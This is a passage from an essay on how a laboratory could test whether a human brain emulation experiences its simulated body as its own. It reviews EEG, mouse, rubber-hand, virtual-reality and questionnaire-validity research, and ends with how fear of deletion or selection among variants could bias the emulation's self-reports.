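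A laboratory would therefore need the woman's own results from before the scan, obtained with the same equipment and intervals. It would also have to measure the intervals on the emulation's clock, since 200 milliseconds in the laboratory would be 100 for her if the emulation ran at half speed. If her vision lagged by a third of a second, a light set to appear after 200 milliseconds would reach her after more than 500. Her binding might then disappear because of the delay, even if she felt fully in control.

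### A knife, a frozen hand and the brain's electrical response

Electrodes on the scalp can detect a reaction within a fraction of a second. In *A threat to a virtual hand elicits motor cortex activation*, González-Franco, Peck and colleagues (2014) gave 19 people a virtual body whose right hand lay exactly where their own did. Over 15 minutes, a knife repeatedly appeared either in the virtual hand or in the table 15 centimetres away. Participants had to keep still, and electrodes on the forearm detected no movement.

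Three signals differed between the conditions. When the knife was in the hand, the P450, a positive voltage that peaks about 450 milliseconds after the event, was larger over the left side of the brain, which controls the right hand. The mu rhythm, an oscillation of about 9 to 12 cycles a second, became weaker, as it does when people move a hand or imagine moving it. The voltage difference between the two sides also shifted as it does before the right hand moves. Participants' brains seemed to be preparing to pull the hand away.

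This is good evidence that people react to a knife in a virtual hand differently from a knife in a table. The evidence linking this reaction to ownership of the hand is weaker. Nearly everyone felt strong ownership, and no condition weakened it, so the team relied on correlations. They report a highly significant correlation of 0.29 between ownership ratings and the P450, but they calculated it from 228 readings from 19 people, apparently one for each of six electrodes in each condition. With one reading per person, a correlation would have to reach about 0.46 to be significant. Stronger ownership also went with a smaller drop in the mu rhythm, whereas one would expect a larger drop if it reflected ownership. González-Franco and colleagues concede that they can't easily separate ownership from empathy, because people also produce a larger P450 when they see pictures of other people's hands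 being hurt.

A harmless fault might work as well as a knife, which is a crude test for someone who has to live in her simulated body. In *Body Ownership Affects the Processing of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Virtual Reality*, Center, Pouke and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play a slingshot game. In one condition, players pulled back the sling with a virtual hand that followed their own. In the other, they aimed with thumbsticks while the virtual body sat still. In a random fifth of the shots, the sling and ball froze for a second at the moment of release, as did the virtual hand if the player was using it. The team meant these freezes to cause breaks in presence, moments when a person stops feeling that she is in the virtual place.

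The researchers had registered their predictions in advance. They expected the freeze to affect the N2, a negative voltage between 220 and 300 milliseconds after the release, only when players had a moving body, and the results matched. The freeze made the N2 more negative by 1.6 microvolts with the moving body (*p* = 0.021) and by 0.3 without it (*p* = 0.64), and the difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.027). The N400, a later negative voltage that also appears when a sentence ends with a word that makes no sense, became much stronger after a freeze in both conditions. The published version, *Virtual body ownership affects the processing of sensorimotor contingencies* (2026), makes the same distinction between the two signals.

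If this is right, the N2 reflects a mismatch between a movement the brain has predicted and what the eyes see, while the N400 reflects a more general recognition that something odd has happened. An engineer would find the N2 more useful, since it might show whether the woman's brain had learned to predict her simulated hand. But more things froze when players had a moving body, which might explain some of the difference. It is also unclear whether players lost their sense of presence at all. Most described glitches that matched the freezes, but when asked what had reminded them of the laboratory, players most often named fatigue or uncomfortable equipment. Center and colleagues accept that the signals may reflect glitches that players noticed without feeling any less present, or that their brains processed unconsciously.

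Both signals are reactions to a sudden change. If the woman's sense of touch had been delayed every day for a year, her brain might have learned to expect the delay, and no single touch would produce an unusual response. She could still feel that her arms belonged to somebody else. To use the N2, the staff would have to freeze her hand now and then and look for a reaction.

### Ten mice and a false paw

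Every test on people needs some instructions, because participants have to know what to look at or keep still for. *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* reports a French experiment on animals that could not be given any. The researchers held each of ten mice by the head, hid its right forepaw under a platform, and placed a painted, 3D-printed copy in view. Two motorised brushes stroked the real and false paws for two minutes, either together or at unrelated moments. A white, arrow-shaped object then swung towards the false paw.

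In both conditions, the mice glanced at the object. About a second later, they looked towards it again after synchronous strokes, but their eyes returned to rest after asynchronous ones (*p* = 0.014). The team chose this time window because the conditions differed there, so the *p* value is too low, but they had found the window with a stricter test that allowed for searching the whole period. Synchrony made less difference when a white block replaced the false paw. Without stroking beforehand, the mice hardly moved their eyes when the object appeared.

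The mice's pupils widened in every condition, as they do when an animal is alert, but widened less after synchronous strokes on the false paw. The researchers had predicted the reverse, because a threat to an embodied paw should be more alarming. They suggest that the mice looked longer at a bright white object, which would make their pupils shrink. That is plausible, but it leaves the longer gaze as the main evidence of embodiment.

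A mouse is very unlikely to look at a false paw to please an experimenter, but it may look for reasons unrelated to ownership. For two minutes, whatever touched the false paw also touched the mouse, so when a strange object approached the false paw, the mouse might have expected to feel it. An animal could learn the same association with an object unlike a paw, such as a light bulb. The weaker result with the block counts against this simple explanation, but the mice saw the block 40 days after the paw, when the threat was no longer new to them.

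Laboratories will probably emulate a mouse long before a person. They could put the emulated mouse through the experiment's two minutes of stroking and compare its gaze with that of living mice. The mouse would need simulated eyes, skin on its forepaw, and the circuits that combine sight with touch and direct the gaze. A match would be a modest success, but finding a fault at this stage would be much better than discovering it in an emulated person.

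### The circularity problem

Researchers learned what these signals mean by studying biological brains. They can treat the N2 as a sign of a mismatch because a living brain contains circuits that compare predicted movements with seen ones. To read the signal the same way in an emulation, the staff must assume that the emulation reproduces those circuits, but that is part of what they are trying to find out.

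If the woman's hand freezes and no N2 appears, she may never have taken on the hand as hers, so her brain made no prediction for the freeze to violate. Or she may fully experience the hand as hers, but the engineers have left out some property of her neurons that produces the voltage. A normal N2 would be ambiguous too. If the engineers had adjusted the model until it reproduced scalp recordings from her life, a normal N2 would be a result of that adjustment and no evidence that she felt anything in particular.

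Doctors face a mild form of this problem when they interpret brain recordings from someone who has had a stroke. They can usually assume that most of the person's brain works like other brains, but nobody could assume that about the first human emulation.

The best reply is to test how a signal responds to known changes in the simulated body, rather than whether it looks normal. The staff could delay the sight of her hand by 100, 200 or 350 milliseconds, freeze the hand or only the object it holds, or put the knife in her hand or in the table beside it. They would mix these with unchanged trials and not tell her which was which. If she had done the same tests in a headset before the scan, they would know how each change had affected her then. A signal that grew, shrank and vanished in the same pattern as before would be hard to explain unless the emulation processed bodily signals in much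 the same way. The match would be weak evidence if the engineers had used the headset recordings to build the model, so they would have to leave those recordings out.

This reply deals with much of the problem, but not all of it. A short computer program could compare where a hand should be with where it appears, and output a number that rose with every delay. It would pass a simple version of the test without any sense of owning a hand. The argument is stronger if several signals that depend on different circuits change as expected, and the woman's reports change with them. Even then, the tests would show that her brain registers a fault in her hand, but not how strongly the hand feels like hers when nothing is wrong.

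### A body that reacts by itself

A signal could also respond correctly because the simulated body produces it without the brain. The Carboncopies Foundation made this criticism of the 2026 fruit fly demonstration, whose body model could already walk by itself. The body's stabilisers could turn a noisy or badly timed command from the brain model into a proper step, so viewers could not see the error. The foundation adds that the fly's surroundings were so simple that there may have been only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video also came from a model of the fly's visual system, while a different model steered the body.

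The foundation concludes that a laboratory should judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as those of the living brain, during a task and at rest, and not by whether the fly reaches its food. The rule is also sound for tests that threaten a virtual hand. A company might buy a ready-made human body for its emulations, designed for films or games. To make the body more lifelike, its designers might have programmed the palms to sweat, the pupils to widen and the heart to race whenever a sharp object comes near. The woman in the virtual bedroom would then pass the knife test every time, even if her brain had not noticed the knife.

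A simulated body should keep some built-in reactions, because living bodies have them too. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes a dead trout that surges upstream towards a rock only because of how its body bends in the current. The human heart has its own pacemaker and beats without commands from the brain. A body model that left out such reactions would be less realistic, and the emulated brain would have to do work that the original brain never did in life.

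The staff therefore need to know which reactions depend on the brain in a living person, so they can check that the same reactions depend on the emulated brain. The Transmitter article points out that all commands for movement pass through the motor neurons, which makes them a natural place to join a model of the nervous system to a model of the body. The sympathetic nerves could serve the same purpose for sweating. If the staff blocked the commands in those nerves, the palms should stay dry when the knife appeared, just as the injection in the armpit stopped the skin responses of the four women. If the palms still sweated, the body model would be producing the response. With its nerves disconnected, the heart should keep beating but no longer speed up or slow down within a second or two of the threat.

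## How far do expectations shape reports of owning a body?

Blocking the nerves would show whether the emulated woman's brain had made her palms sweat, but not why. People can have a reaction, or even a feeling, because the situation suggests they should. A volunteer shown a rubber hand can probably guess that the experimenter hopes he will feel something odd about it. The woman in the virtual bedroom could guess even more easily what the staff wanted to know when they asked whether her arms felt like hers.

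Psychologists call such hints demand characteristics. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, quote Martin Orne's 1962 definition of them as "the totality of cues which convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject". The cues include the instructions, the apparatus, campus rumours and the questions. Orne pointed out that anyone who takes the same test twice, with a treatment in between, can tell that the experimenter expects a change.

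### Faking, imagining and phenomenological control

A participant who has guessed the hypothesis may ignore it, work against it or go along with it. Corneille and Lush describe three ways of going along with it. He can fake, by agreeing that the rubber hand feels like his when he feels nothing. He can deliberately imagine that the hand is his and truthfully report what he imagined. Or he can use phenomenological control, which means changing his experience to fit what he expects without feeling that he is doing so.

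Hypnosis provides the clearest examples. A hypnotist suggests that a woman's arm can't move, and when she tries to lift it, the arm seems to resist. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020) report in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion* that the hypnotist's ritual, or formal induction, strengthens people's responses to such suggestions by only about 10 percent. Litwin and colleagues used the arm suggestion without hypnosis, as a comparison for the rubber hand illusion. People differ widely in how strongly they respond, and a person's score stays fairly stable for as long as 25 years.

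Phenomenological control differs from lying and from compliance. Corneille and Lush describe a 1966 experiment in which people tasted distilled water and had to say whether it contained salt. About 30 percent later said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Some may have been exaggerating, but anyone who did taste salt was reporting the taste truthfully, even though the water contained none.

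Asking people afterwards whether they had guessed the hypothesis does not solve the problem. Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start of an experiment, and none of them admitted knowing it in the interview at the end.

### What people expect from the rubber hand

Rubber hand experiments typically use control statements, such as the one about having an extra hand, and an asynchronous condition to guard against demand characteristics. Both safeguards depend on participants having no reason to expect that they should agree more with the illusion statements than with the control statements, or feel a stronger illusion during synchronous stroking than during asynchronous stroking.

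In 2020 Peter Lush tested this by describing the rubber hand procedure to people, showing them a video and asking what they would expect to feel. *What Do Participants Expect to Experience in the Rubber Hand Illusion?* (Reader, 2022) gives the median answers of those who had never heard of the illusion, on a scale from −3 to +3.

| | Synchronous stroking | Asynchronous stroking |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion statements | 2 | 0.67 |
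| Control statements | −0.33 | −0.83 |

Real experiments produce the same order. A group of volunteers could therefore pass both standard checks by answering as they thought they should, even if they felt nothing.

Lush told participants that the procedure was meant to change experience and showed them the two conditions side by side. Reader removed these hints and analysed answers from 58 psychology students who did not know the illusion. Still, 72 percent expected more from synchronous stroking, and 97 percent expected the experiences described in the illusion statements more than those in the control statements.

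Reader also asked the students to write down what they would expect before they read any statements. Of the 36 who saw the synchronous video first, only 8 (22 percent) wrote that the rubber hand might feel like their own. The other 22 saw the asynchronous video first, so they had already read the questionnaire when they reached the synchronous one. Of these, 13 (59 percent) mentioned ownership. Having another video to compare may have contributed, but some of them probably got the idea from the questionnaire.

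Expectations can also confound measures of behaviour and sweat. In *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021) asked 140 people where they would judge their hidden hand to be. On average they expected a drift of 4.5 centimetres towards the rubber hand after synchronous stroking and 1.7 centimetres after asynchronous stroking. In a second study, 45 people also expected a larger skin conductance response in the synchronous condition.

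But the actual drift is much smaller. In the experiment by Lush, Botan and colleagues, people who were not told which condition to expect more from drifted by 0.93 and 0.38 centimetres. If they were only pointing to where they thought their hand should seem to be, they would probably have pointed further away. Expectancy studies can show that a control might fail, as Orne recognised, but not that expectations caused the result of any particular experiment.

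### Hypnotisability in 353 students

The Sussex researchers therefore tried to test the cause directly, reasoning that if demand characteristics influence the illusion, it should be stronger in people who respond strongly to suggestion (NeuroBanter, *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?*, 2020). Lush and colleagues first gave 353 students a hypnosis scale with ten suggestions, scored from 0 to 5. The average score was about 1.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.75.

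The students then heard a recorded explanation of the rubber hand illusion. The researchers told 114 of them to expect it after synchronous stroking and 115 to expect it after asynchronous stroking, and did not tell the other 124 when to expect it. Everyone rated how much they expected to feel in each condition, then had a minute of each kind of stroking.

Students who had heard that asynchronous stroking would produce the illusion still expected a stronger illusion from synchronous stroking (0.9 against 0.2, on a scale from −3 to +3). Lush and colleagues found no clear evidence that the instructions had shifted expectations in the intended direction (*p* = 0.153), so they could not use the instructions to test whether expectations cause the illusion. They suggest that some students already knew about the illusion, or that a lifetime of seeing touches as they feel them influenced students'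 expectations more than the recording did.

After synchronous stroking, hypnotisability correlated at 0.26 with the average of three ratings, two of touch and one of ownership, and at 0.11 with proprioceptive drift. The next table gives the share of the variation between people that hypnotisability accounted for.

| Measure | Synchronous stroking | Asynchronous stroking |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of touch and ownership | 9% | 9% |
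| Rating of a visual hallucination | 11% | 12% |
| Proprioceptive drift | 2% | 0.3% |

Hypnotisability predicted illusion ratings no better in the synchronous condition, which produces the illusion, than in the asynchronous condition, which is supposed to prevent it. The team had preregistered a test of whether hypnotisability was related to the difference between the two ratings. In the 124 students without guidance, the estimate was almost exactly zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.46 to 0.46 rating points per point of hypnotisability, so this group alone could not rule out a substantial relation.

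Lush and colleagues concluded that phenomenological control explains at least part of the rubber hand illusion. Lush's earlier expectancy study had prompted the stronger claim, reported in the University of Sussex's *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion*, that existing accounts of the illusion might be entirely due to suggestion.

### Two replies and an answer

Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, repeated the test of the difference on all 353 students. Its correlation with hypnotisability was −0.07, and the data were 5.7 times more likely if there was no relation than if there was one. For drift, the data were too weak to clearly favour either. When the team divided the students into four groups by hypnotisability, even the least hypnotisable group agreed on average with the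 illusion statements after synchronous stroking and gave lower ratings after asynchronous stroking.

This does not fit the Sussex theory well. If people feel more in the synchronous condition because they expect to, the difference between conditions should be largest in those who are best at turning expectations into experience. Ehrsson and colleagues also point out that the difference was similar in all three instruction groups, but this is much weaker evidence because the instructions had not changed expectations as planned.

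Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, fitted a straight line to the ratings in each condition:

synchronous rating = 0.33 + 0.58 × hypnotisability

asynchronous rating = −1.47 + 0.68 × hypnotisability

The lines are nearly parallel. For a student of average hypnotisability, they predict ratings of about 1.3 and −0.4, a gap of 1.6 points. A student's hypnotisability would have to be about 2.8 points higher, or nearly four standard deviations, to raise a synchronous rating by that much. Using a more suitable statistical model, Slater and Ehrsson concluded that the type of stroking mattered two to three times as much as hypnotisability or expectations, and that expectations hardly mattered.

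Lush and Seth (2022) replied to Ehrsson and colleagues that the asynchronous condition is not a fair control, because people expect less from it. This gap in expectations did not vary detectably with hypnotisability (correlation −0.08). On their account, everyone tries to meet the same expectations, but highly hypnotisable people do so by generating the experience, while the others just choose a higher number. The difference in ratings between conditions could then be the same in both groups even though only one felt anything.

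They also looked at the ownership statement on its own. Students agreed with it less (0.7 on average) than with the two touch statements (1.9 and 1.2). On the fitted line, the ownership rating reached 1, the mildest level of agreement, only for the 31 percent of students who scored above 2 for hypnotisability. Ehrsson's result for the least hypnotisable group may therefore mostly reflect feelings of touch. Lush and Seth add that only students who started with the asynchronous condition agreed, on average, that the hand felt like theirs. Those students had already read the questionnaire, so this fits Reader's finding.

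### The raw rating or the difference?

The dispute comes down to which number measures the illusion. A simple model shows why the choice matters:

difference between conditions = effect of matching signals + (effect of expectations in the synchronous condition − effect of expectations in the asynchronous condition)

Ehrsson and colleagues use the difference between the synchronous and asynchronous ratings to measure the illusion, because subtraction removes anything that raises both ratings equally, such as a habit of agreeing with odd statements. Lush and Seth reply that expectations affect the two ratings unequally, so subtraction does not fully remove their effect. They prefer to interpret the raw synchronous rating.

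Each side has a good objection to the other's measure. The raw rating must reflect something besides the illusion, since hypnotisability predicts asynchronous ratings and hallucinations just as well. The difference between synchronous and asynchronous ratings mixes the effect of matching signals with the effect of unequal expectations. Slater and Ehrsson's comparison can't separate the two, because it counts the effect of any expectations that synchronous stroking creates as an effect of the stroking itself.

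Lush and Seth's explanation of the parallel lines is possible, but it requires that less hypnotisable people exaggerate by about as much as highly hypnotisable people really feel. Lush and Seth have no independent evidence that this happened. A more mundane explanation is that the rating scale stops at 3, which could hide a larger difference in highly hypnotisable people.

Experiments that vary the delay provide better evidence for the role of matching signals. Ehrsson and colleagues cite several in which the illusion weakened gradually as the delay grew and disappeared beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. Few participants can know how strong the illusion should be at a delay of 150 milliseconds. Lush and Seth object that nobody has shown these experiments to be free of demand characteristics, and participants might expect a weaker illusion the more clearly they notice a mismatch. This could explain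 some of the pattern.

Matching signals probably contribute to the illusion, but the data from the 353 students cannot show how much. Some researchers consider the question closer to settled. Roel Lesur, Turmo Vidal and colleagues (2026) write in *Researching Body Perception* that the two replies "sensitively addressed" the criticisms, though Matthew Longo, a member of their team, also co-wrote the first reply.

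### Can suggestion reverse the illusion?

If the Sussex theory is right, a strong enough suggestion should reverse the illusion. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* describes a preregistered experiment to test this. The participants are in the top 10 percent for phenomenological control. They go through the usual procedure, then repeat it after suggestions that it will have the opposite effect. The researchers compare ownership ratings and proprioceptive drift before and after the suggestions.

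No results seem to have appeared by December 2026. The posted abstract still has "XX" in place of the number of participants and "were/were not" where the findings should be.

If these participants failed to reverse the illusion, it would be a serious setback for the theory, because they should be better at it than almost anyone. A reversal would be less conclusive. It would show that direct suggestion can outweigh matching signals in unusually responsive people, but most people are less responsive and the hints in an ordinary experiment are weaker. It would therefore not show that suggestion causes the illusion in ordinary experiments.

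### Kicking soap bubbles in Giessen

Forster, Karimpur and Fiehler (2022) extended the question from rubber hands to virtual bodies and places in *Demand characteristics challenge effects in embodiment and presence*. They had 44 people in headsets burst virtual soap bubbles with their feet. In some rounds the avatar moved with them, in others it lagged by a third of a second (30 frames at 90 frames per second), and in others it was invisible. A separate group of 111 people watched videos of these conditions online and rated what they would expect to feel.

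The table shows how much each change raised ratings on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Rating | No lag: expected online | No lag: felt in headset | Visible avatar: expected online | Visible avatar: felt in headset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Self-location | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Agency | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Presence | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The online group correctly guessed the direction of every effect, although the effect of a visible avatar on self-location was not significant in the headset group. They also expected to be more afraid when the virtual floor dropped away than when it only changed colour, as the headset group was. The researchers told the headset group that the experiment was about the precision of motion tracking, but asked them about the avatar after each round, so people could probably tell that this was not the real purpose.

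The online group was less accurate about the size of the effects. They underestimated how much the lag would matter for ownership and self-location, and overestimated the importance of seeing the avatar. If people in the headset had merely acted out the same expectations, the two groups' results should have been closer. Moving with the avatar probably also affected the reports, although people may form different expectations once inside the headset.

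Forster and colleagues measured suggestibility without mentioning hypnosis, using exercises such as telling people to expect a sweet taste. More suggestible people gave higher ratings of ownership and self-location when the avatar lagged, but their ratings were not detectably higher when it moved in sync with them. The difference between the conditions was therefore smaller in more suggestible people, the opposite of what we would expect if suggestibility had produced it. Here too, ratings may have been too close to the top of the scale to rise much further. Ownership ratings for a visible avatar without lag averaged about 5.2 out of 6, as calculated from the published model.

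Forster (2023) notes in *The self in extended reality* that only embodiment researchers were debating demand characteristics, although presence research has the same problem. The thesis also describes an experiment with a virtual pit in which removing a depth cue lowered presence ratings but increased skin conductance responses. A single expectation about the pit seems unlikely to have moved the two in opposite directions. So even if expectations influence both kinds of measure, they don't fully explain either.

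### An emulation that knows it is being checked

The emulated woman would know much more about the purpose of the test than any of these volunteers did. If the staff ask whether her arms feel like her own, she will know they hope for a "yes". She may also have read before the scan that an uploaded person would feel like a ghost. Even if she doesn't mean to deceive anyone, either idea could influence what she reports and, if she is high in phenomenological control, what she feels.

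Suppose two women wake in identical simulated bodies. One expects to feel like a ghost, and the staff have told the other that everyone before her felt normal. The first reports that her arms seem foreign, and the second that hers feel fine. Both may be describing their experience accurately, but a faster touch signal might not relieve the first woman's distress, and the second woman's comfort wouldn't prove that the body model worked well. Someone less responsive to suggestion might feel dreadful in the same body.

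The rubber hand data give a rough idea of how large such effects could be. Slater and Ehrsson's fitted line predicts that two people, one two standard deviations above average hypnotisability and the other two below, would differ by about 1.7 points on a seven-point scale, which is about as large as the effect of synchronous stroking. Nobody knows whether the relation would be the same for questions about a simulated body.

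Comparing the woman with her own baseline would solve only part of the problem. A good emulation should inherit her hypnotisability, so much of that trait's effect would cancel out, as it does when researchers subtract the asynchronous rating. Her expectations would not cancel out, because before the scan she had no particular reason to doubt that her arms were hers, and now she knows that they are software. A change in her score could come from the simulated body, from her beliefs about it, or from both. Lush and Seth make the same objection to the asynchronous condition.

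Telling her about a fault could also make it feel worse. The people in Giessen who only watched videos predicted that a lag of a third of a second would lower ownership by 1.6 points. If the staff told her that her sense of touch lagged by the same amount, she might start to feel estranged from hands that had not bothered her before.

Repeated questionnaires might have a similar influence. Forster and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking people about motion sickness before they used virtual reality raised their sickness scores afterwards. A woman who reads statements about veils, foreign limbs and lifeless surroundings every week may begin to look for them. It would be safer to ask her to describe in her own words how she feels before showing her the statements. Roel Lesur and colleagues recommend adding such open descriptions to experiments on body perception, although they acknowledge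 that researchers can influence those too.

The staff could also ask her, before the scan, to write down what she expects to feel as an emulation. If she predicted that her hands would feel numb and later reported that they did, either a fault or the prediction could be the cause. But if she complained that her left foot always seemed to touch the floor before her right, without having predicted it or been asked about her feet, expectations would be a much less likely explanation, and the engineers should start by checking the foot.

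## Why might an emulation's own account be wrong?

Expectations are only one reason the emulated woman's account might mislead the staff. She might state a fact when they wanted to know about a feeling, or judge her body by different standards than she did in life. She might hide a problem because she feared the consequences, or not know she had one. The staff might also have kept this version of her because it gave the best answers.

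### Answers that are literally true

The clinical scales for depersonalization contain statements that patients know are literally false, such as that a part of their body belongs to somebody else. *Recognizing Trauma-related Dissociation Behind Psychotic Phenomena* notes that the diagnosis depends on that knowledge. But some of the statements would be true of the emulated woman. Her surroundings are simulated, and if the engineers left out her stomach, she really has lost the sensation of hunger.

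People with neurological illnesses have a similar problem with psychiatric questionnaires. Gass (1992), in *MMPI-2 interpretation of patients with cerebrovascular disease*, examined a 370-item version of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI-2), a questionnaire about personality and mental disorder. In 110 patients with diseased blood vessels in the brain, 21 items that describe neurological complaints tended to raise scores on four of the psychiatric scales, so a patient who described his illness accurately could seem more disturbed than he was.

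The closest human parallel to a poor simulated body may be a spinal cord injury, which leaves the brain intact but cuts off many of the body's signals. Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2012), in *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury*, gave the Cambridge scale to 30 patients, who averaged 41.1, and 16 healthy people, who averaged 22.8. Only three of the 28 items differed significantly between the groups: feeling that parts of the body don't belong to oneself, having to touch oneself to be sure of having a body, and losing bodily sensations such as hunger and thirst.

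Lenggenhager and colleagues interpret the scores as a real disturbance of embodiment. Patients may have scored higher on the item about lost sensations simply because it nearly describes their injury. The item about body parts that don't belong is harder to explain this way, because a man can know that a leg is his and still feel that it isn't. Patients reported pinching their legs to reassure themselves. This item also showed the only one of the three differences large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for comparing 28 items. The patients' higher total probably reflects both literal descriptions of the injury and real estrangement from the body.

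Visual snow syndrome is more ambiguous. People who have it see flickering dots, like television static, across everything they look at. *The Psychiatric Symptomology of Visual Snow Syndrome* reports that more than 25 percent of patients scored above the cut-off for depersonalization, and that scores rose with the number of visual symptoms. A patient who agrees that she sees the world through a veil may be describing the static, or the static may have made the world feel unreal to her.

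Deleting items that could be literally true has not worked well with the MMPI-2. Edwards, Dahmen and colleagues (2003), in *Personality Assessment in Neuropsychology*, applied three such corrections to 35 people with head injuries and 35 psychiatric patients. The longest removed 37 items and changed which two scales were highest for 80 percent of the people with head injuries and 71 percent of the psychiatric patients. Both groups had agreed with about the same number of the deleted items. A laboratory that deleted every statement that might be true of an emulation could likewise lose the ones that would reveal derealization.

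A better approach is to keep the items and have an interviewer ask the woman what she means by her answers. The staff could also change her signals without telling her, for example by correcting a delay. If she calls her body strange only because it is software, her answer should stay the same. There is a precedent in people with phantom limb pain. In *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests*, 26 of 33 patients said that their body felt strange or different, but only 19 said so after a centrifuge had stimulated their balance organs. They were still missing a limb, so at least some of them must have been reporting more than that fact, although being asked twice may have influenced their answers.

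### Changing standards

A man with chronic back pain rates it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then a kidney stone teaches him what severe pain is like, and he rates the same back pain 3. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, use this example to explain response shift, which occurs when a change in scores is not fully explained by a change in what the test is meant to measure. The man has recalibrated his scale. People can also change their minds about which parts of life matter most, or what a word such as "health" includes.

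Response shift violates measurement invariance, the condition that the same score means the same thing at both times. Statisticians often write the relation between a score and the state it measures as a straight line:

score = *a* + *b* × true state + random error

The score has the same meaning before and after the scan only if *a* and *b* stay the same. Suppose *b* is 1 and the woman's true level of derealization is 10 throughout. Before the scan, *a* is 0, so she scores about 10. After a year in simulated rooms, she has come to think of slight flatness as normal, and *a* has fallen to −4. She now scores about 6, and the staff wrongly conclude that her derealization has improved.

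To test invariance, researchers fit such a line to each item, using many people's answers, and check whether the same values of *a* and *b* work on both occasions. A laboratory with one emulated person could not do this. Even with hundreds of emulated people, the method works only if some items have kept the same meaning. If *a* had fallen on every item in the same pattern that a real improvement would produce, the analysis would show an improvement.

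Response shift is common in living patients but usually small. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 150 studies in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. Response shift appeared in 130 of the studies, but in only 16.3 percent of the 4,868 effects tested. Most of the median recalibration effects were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, or two to three points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. At a reliability of 0.8, one person's score must change by 12 points to count as a real change, so a shift of this size would rarely matter for a single emulation. But the woman's shift may be larger, because these patients kept the bodies they were born with, while she can compare her new body only with her memory of the old one.

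A common safeguard is the then-test, in which people re-rate their earlier state from their present perspective. If an emulated woman rated her body 6 while she was alive and now rates that same living body 8, her standards have probably changed. She may also be misremembering. Vanier and colleagues describe evidence that people partly infer their past from what they think must have happened. If she believes that uploading made her worse, she may remember her old body as better than it was.

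Vignettes, which are short descriptions of other people, depend less on memory. Before the scan, she could rate several, such as one about a man whose hands feel numb every morning, and her emulation could later rate the same ones. A change in the ratings would suggest that her standards had changed. Her husband's account of how she seems could be unreliable too, because *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods* argues that response shift can also affect people's ratings of others. After a year of visiting her on a screen, he may have forgotten how lively she used to be.

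With an emulation, the staff could also check her ratings by saving a copy of her on her first day, starting it a year later in the current body and asking it for a rating. The copy would still have her old standards, but starting it would create another person for the sake of this check.

### Rewards and penalties

The woman may say that her arms feel fine because she expects the staff to pause, alter or delete her if she scores badly. Or she may exaggerate her problems because she hopes that a bad score will get her a better body. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at several levels of quality, and want the law to make clear who is liable for defects in the model. A customer on the cheapest level could then gain from exaggerating. Linssen and Koene also consider that a suffering emulation might ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. If the woman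 feared that the staff would take a high distress score as a sign that she wanted this, she might play her distress down.

Clinical questionnaires often include validity scales to detect such answers. The restructured version of the MMPI-2 has ten, which cover inconsistent answers, exaggerated problems and denied ones. Scores average about 50 in the general population, with a standard deviation of about 10. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* counted people as definitely exaggerating if they scored 120 or more on the main scale for rare symptoms, and as definitely hiding problems if they scored 80 or more on one of the scales for denial. The exaggeration threshold is about seven standard deviations above average, which protects honest patients from accusation but misses a lot of moderate exaggeration.

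*The detection of malingering in whiplash-related injuries* describes a study by Greiffenstein and Baker of people seeking compensation after head injuries. The claimants' average score on the older MMPI-2 scale for rare symptoms was below the level that would invalidate a test, and the groups did not differ. The review concludes that the scale is not sensitive enough to detect faked psychiatric symptoms in such cases. But few of the claimants may have faked psychiatric symptoms, since someone seeking compensation for a head injury has more reason to complain of poor memory.

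With an emulation, false accusations of faking or exaggerating symptoms may be the bigger danger. *Indicators to distinguish symptom accentuators from symptom producers* used a questionnaire of 75 implausible, rare or extreme symptoms that genuine patients seldom report, including neurological complaints that make no anatomical sense. An emulated woman might honestly report that she has no pulse, or that her left side feels everything a moment before her right. Few living patients would report either symptom, but gaps or errors in the body model could easily cause both.

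Examples of the woman's own faking would help staff recognize her false answers better than examples from other people. In *Diagnosis of Pain Deception Using Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2*, one group of participants gave false pain ratings to a researcher who did not know which group they were in. Before the scan, the woman could likewise fill in each questionnaire honestly, then as if she were desperate for a new body, then as if she were hiding distress. Her answers would show the staff which items she changes when she pretends, though she might pretend differently when her life depended on it.

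The laboratory should also try to remove the emulation's reasons for lying. The people who test her could be independent of those who decide whether she keeps running, and the laboratory could promise before the scan that no score would lead to deletion. But she can't inspect the computer from inside the simulation, so she would have to trust that the promise still held, and that it had held for any earlier version of her.

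### The best of a thousand variants

A company can get misleading reports by choosing among emulations, even if none of them lie. Linssen and Koene expect that engineers will be able to make many different emulations from the same brain scan, because they must choose things like the length of each time step and the level of detail in each neuron. Linssen and Koene do not intend test results to be scores to improve, but competing companies may treat them that way.

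Suppose a company makes 1,000 variants of one woman, asks each how much her body feels like her own, and keeps the one with the highest score. This example and its figures are not from Linssen and Koene. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 1,000 will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average on average. Suppose also that the correlation between the score and how the variants really feel is 0.5. When both follow a bell curve,

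expected true state = correlation × score

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The expected true state of the chosen variant is therefore only about 1.6 above average. The rest of its lead comes from whatever else raises scores, such as cheerfulness, a habit of agreeing or luck.

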